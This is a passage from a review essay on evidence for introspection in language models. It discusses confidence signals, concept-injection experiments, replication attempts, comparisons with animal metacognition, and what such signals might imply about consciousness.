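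The same objection applies to the models that Binder and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour. Such a model could silently work out its answer and then check, for instance, whether it is even. The model would have privileged access, because another model couldn't do this as well, but it would only have done the original task early and examined the result.

Singh and colleagues consider a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose things like condos and refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights, from −100 to 100, for five features. The models saw examples of choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with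 the weights that drove the models' choices. Versions without the training couldn't guess those weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about what buyers want doesn't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that even here, the models might have stored facts about their preferences during training and later recalled them. A model trained on its record of right and wrong answers could likewise report confidence by recalling that record. Some of the networks that Yax and colleagues trained seemed to memorize how the original model had done on particular questions.

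### What the evidence on confidence supplies

The term "second-order" has two meanings in this dispute. For Fleming and Daw, confidence is second-order if it comes from a partly separate evaluation of the answer. For Singh and colleagues, a computation is second-order if it is about another state or process in the system. A signal can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, a separate process might represent that a hare's nest isn't called a burrow, which is information about hares, without representing that the system doesn't know the word.

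Singh and colleagues ask for experiments in which the two accounts predict different behaviour, and for evidence about the mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues provide much of both by studying which errors Gemma rejects and by swapping its hidden states. However, a second reading of the same text could still explain most of their results.

It is harder to establish what the evaluation is about. Singh and colleagues borrow a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey, who asks what we gain by calling something a representation rather than just a reliable link in a causal chain. They name three properties that would strengthen the case, but concede that none would be conclusive.

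If a confidence signal represents "my answer is probably wrong", it should respond to many kinds of wrong answer. But confidence often stays high on errors that a model makes every time, and it often falls when a question merely has several right answers. This pattern suggests that the signal represents something narrower, such as "I recall this weakly". That would still be about the model, and Singh and colleagues accept that narrow representations needn't generalize that far. But weak recall can lower confidence without the network representing that its recall is weak.

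For a confidence signal to count as introspection, later processing should also use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to decide when to hedge. There is partial evidence for this. Models decline more questions when their confidence is low, and Gemma changed nearly all the answers it had flagged as wrong. But a model can replace a wrong answer without treating the mistake as its own, just as a person can correct a stranger's. It would be stronger evidence if a model hedged or looked something up because it knew little about the subject, provided it wasn't just reacting to the subject's obscurity.

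What a signal represents should also be distinguishable from what triggers it. If a detector is meant to represent tampering but may only measure the size of a hidden state, researchers can look for cases where the state is large without any tampering. For confidence, the equivalent cases are wrong answers on familiar subjects and wrong answers that the model strongly favors. Signals do much worse on these cases, though some probes still beat chance. So in these cases, confidence often tracks familiarity or how strongly the model favors an answer, rather than whether the answer is correct.

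*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* is more dismissive, arguing that judging your own uncertainty doesn't require anything as robust as introspection, and that a model can recognize a fruitless line of reasoning in its own text just as it would in a user's. It also questions why training would produce introspection, since a language model mostly learns to predict text that people wrote.

That last argument is weaker for confidence than for most other inner states, because training for calibrated confidence rewards a model for accurately estimating its chances of being right. But the model can earn most of that reward by basing its confidence on how consistent its answers are. *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* adds that an ability learned for one purpose need not extend to others, so even a model with real insight into its uncertainty might have no insight into its motives.

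### The dispute over animals

Psychologists have had the same argument about animals. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could on some trials choose between taking a memory test and declining it for a less attractive reward. They did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take. When Hampton left out the picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined more often. The monkeys chose before seeing the test, so unlike the dolphin with its tones, they couldn't have based their choice on how hard the test looked.

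Carruthers proposed a first-order explanation of such results in 2008. An animal can believe something weakly without believing that its belief is weak. If the monkey has only a faint memory of the picture, the prospect of a better reward attracts it less, so it chooses the safe option. This explanation requires the monkey to have beliefs about pictures and food, but not about its own mind.

The same year, Adam Kepecs and colleagues published recordings from the brains of rats trained to indicate, by moving, which of two odours dominated a mixture. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, fired at rates that matched a mathematical model of confidence. Learned associations between particular odours and rewards couldn't readily explain this match. The rats were also willing to wait longer for a reward when the model predicted higher confidence.

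Singh and colleagues cite the recordings as an example of the combined behavioural and neural evidence needed for progress. The recordings helped answer the objection that animals only learn which stimuli are poorly rewarded. But they didn't refute Carruthers, because the confidence model that fitted the neurons' activity computes confidence from the quality of the evidence behind the choice, so it is a first-order model.

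Research on language models could go further because experimenters can change any hidden state and observe the effect. Kumaran and colleagues' swaps are stronger evidence of causation than recordings alone. But Carruthers could give the same reply about Gemma, which might hold "form" weakly as the word for a hare's nest without representing that it holds it weakly.

### Concept injection

The most discussed test of introspection in language models uses planted concepts rather than confidence. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, planted a known concept in a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Planting the concept gives the question a known right answer, which ordinary self-reports lack.

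Lindsey recorded a model's hidden states just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its hidden states during some trials, and asked what it detected. To succeed, the model had to name the concept. It also had to report the injection before the concept had influenced its text, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer by reading its own output.

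Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models reported one. Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The injections didn't make the models say yes more often, which counts against the idea that injection simply makes a model agreeable.

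The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognized the concept as an injected thought. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and acknowledges that the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state.

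Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to confidence because models were asked about their own answers. Lindsey forced a model to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had injected a vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the word, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. So the model's judgment seems to depend on its hidden states before the answer. The model may be comparing its answer with an earlier plan, or the injected concept may just make "bread" fit the context better.

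Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's main test only distinguishes normal trials from disturbed ones. A model might notice that something is odd without detecting a change to its hidden states. They added a "gaslight" condition, which disturbs the model only through a prompt saying it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to that concept.

Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting a fair number of injections with few false alarms. But they also often described the gaslight trials as injections, which is understandable, since the only other option was that nothing had happened. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the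 three-option version.

The control shows that these models' reports don't track injections specifically, but the models may still have some access to their states, because knowing what is on your mind is different from knowing how it got there. You can notice that a tune is stuck in your head without knowing where you heard it. Singh and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, and say that models could probably learn to tell the two disturbances apart. They couldn't test the Claude models because outsiders don't have access to those models' hidden states.

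Other attempts to replicate the result have had mixed outcomes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models can notice an injection without reliably identifying what was injected, and that they often guess common words. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no cases that met Lindsey's definition in a much larger open model, even after searching over layers and injection strengths. *Introspection or entropy* tested whether injection also makes open models more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated factual questions. It concluded that the models meet neither Lindsey's requirement of an internal route to the report nor the requirement that they represent the state.

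The most extensive review so far is Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), which repeats existing experiments on a wide range of models and tests explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations account for much of the apparent ability and generally undermine the case for introspection. The best candidates for introspection are commercial models that only their developers can examine, so Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that those models are different. That burden of proof is reasonable, though a failure in an open model is only indirect evidence about Claude.

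### Predicting and controlling activations

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to report a quantity calculated from its own hidden states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and calculated a number from its hidden state for each one. They labelled each sentence high or low according to its number, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did much better than chance, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its hidden states.

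Singh and colleagues point out that a model might be able to predict the labels from the sentences alone. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues chose the number by training a probe to recognize ethical violations. A model could get those labels right by identifying which sentences describe bad behaviour. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, the number still came from the hidden states but no longer matched any obvious feature of the sentences. Llama's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

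In the other version, Ji-An and colleagues used the directions along which the hidden states varied most. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the network's representation of the words before any layer had processed them. These probes matched or beat the model's own predictions, so the task didn't require access to later hidden states.

But the shuffled labels are a demanding test. A person couldn't report the activity of an arbitrary collection of neurons either, yet might still be able to report a mood. So Llama's failure removes the evidence for introspection but isn't strong evidence that Llama lacks it. Singh and colleagues say that a better version of the task might still demonstrate privileged access.

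They found the same weakness in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model reads a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and predicts on a three-level scale how strongly its hidden states favour what it had learned or what the text claims. For the strength of the learned fact, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a probe given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time. The probe probably had an advantage because it could learn from far more examples than the 30 in Gemma's prompt. But its success shows that much of the answer can be predicted from the two names, perhaps because they reveal how well known the subject is.

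Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could shift their hidden states in a requested direction to some extent. Lindsey similarly reported that when models were told to think about aquariums while copying out a sentence, their hidden states came to resemble the aquarium vector. The resemblance was weaker when they were told not to think about aquariums, but still above the baseline. Other prompts that mentioned the word positively or negatively produced a smaller difference or none, so the effect isn't due only to the word's presence.

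This is control in a practical sense, but it needn't involve monitoring. A model can follow an instruction to write sadly without checking whether its hidden states are sad. Singh and colleagues think the same ability could explain Ji-An and colleagues' result. Lindsey agrees that controlling a state may not require awareness of it. A better test of monitoring would be to give the model a target, disturb its hidden states partway through and see whether it corrects them.

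### What confidence could show about consciousness

Some theories of consciousness give self-monitoring a central role. In Rosenthal's version of the higher-order theory, the monitoring is a thought that you are in a particular mental state. The theory would give us some reason to consider a model conscious of its uncertainty if its confidence signal included the thought "I am unsure", but not if the signal only meant "that answer is doubtful". A case for consciousness based on this theory therefore depends on the same missing evidence as the case for introspection in the strong sense.

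A related theory concerns a mechanism that separates reliable perceptions from noise. Butlin, Long and colleagues included this kind of monitoring among their indicators of consciousness in a 2023 report on AI. A language model's confidence in an answer is somewhat similar, but the indicator concerns perception, while confidence in a date, for example, mostly concerns stored facts. The researchers also meant the indicators to be considered together, so satisfying one wouldn't be enough for a model to qualify as conscious.

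Global workspace theory starts instead from the observation that only a small part of what a person's brain processes is available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report that language models have a similar division, with a privileged set of representations that the model can put into words and reason with. This is access consciousness, which is defined by how a system can use information. They take no position on whether it comes with subjective experience. A confidence signal that a model can state and act on would have some of the features of access consciousness.

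*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* gives another reason to care whether confidence signals amount to introspection. If a model could introspect reliably, we would have more reason to believe what it tells us about its feelings. But good calibration on trivia doesn't provide much support for such testimony. Researchers can mark trivia answers to find out whether 90% confidence was justified, but they have no answer key for a model's claim to be anxious. Lindsey is similarly cautious about replies in which Claude detected an injection and then described an emotional reaction to it, since the experiment can verify only the detection.

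Poorly calibrated confidence wouldn't show that a model lacks experience. People who are dreaming have vivid experiences and usually don't realize they are dreaming. Unless a theory makes self-monitoring necessary for consciousness, a network's calibration, good or bad, doesn't settle whether it is conscious.

### What would change each side's mind

People who hold a functional account should stop claiming that a particular model introspects if its confidence signal does not affect its behaviour. An experimenter could test this by removing the signal and checking whether the model still declines the same questions. If it did, the signal would be a by-product. Those who also accept Song and colleagues' condition should drop the claim if an outsider using the same amount of computation could predict the model's errors as well as the model can.

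The strong account is harder to test. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct criterion, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. Even a model that could tell injections from misleading prompts wouldn't satisfy them. But their three properties suggest an experiment on confidence. Researchers could disrupt a model's recall in several unrelated ways while keeping the question and answer the same. A representation of failed recall should respond to every disruption, lead the model to hedge or check, and stay inactive when the model's hidden states are unusual but its recall is intact. If a model did all this without training on the task, the distinction between tracking a failure and representing it would start to look terminological.

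An inferential account predicts that a model should have little advantage over an equally capable observer with the same evidence. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* criticizes researchers for dropping the comparison with outside observers. The criticism is fair for much of the work on concept injection, but Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues have made such comparisons for correctness. The small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found came from probes on hidden states, not from anything the models said. If a model's stated confidence predicted correctness much better than an observer who knew the same facts and had seen the model's record, that would be strong evidence against the inferential account.
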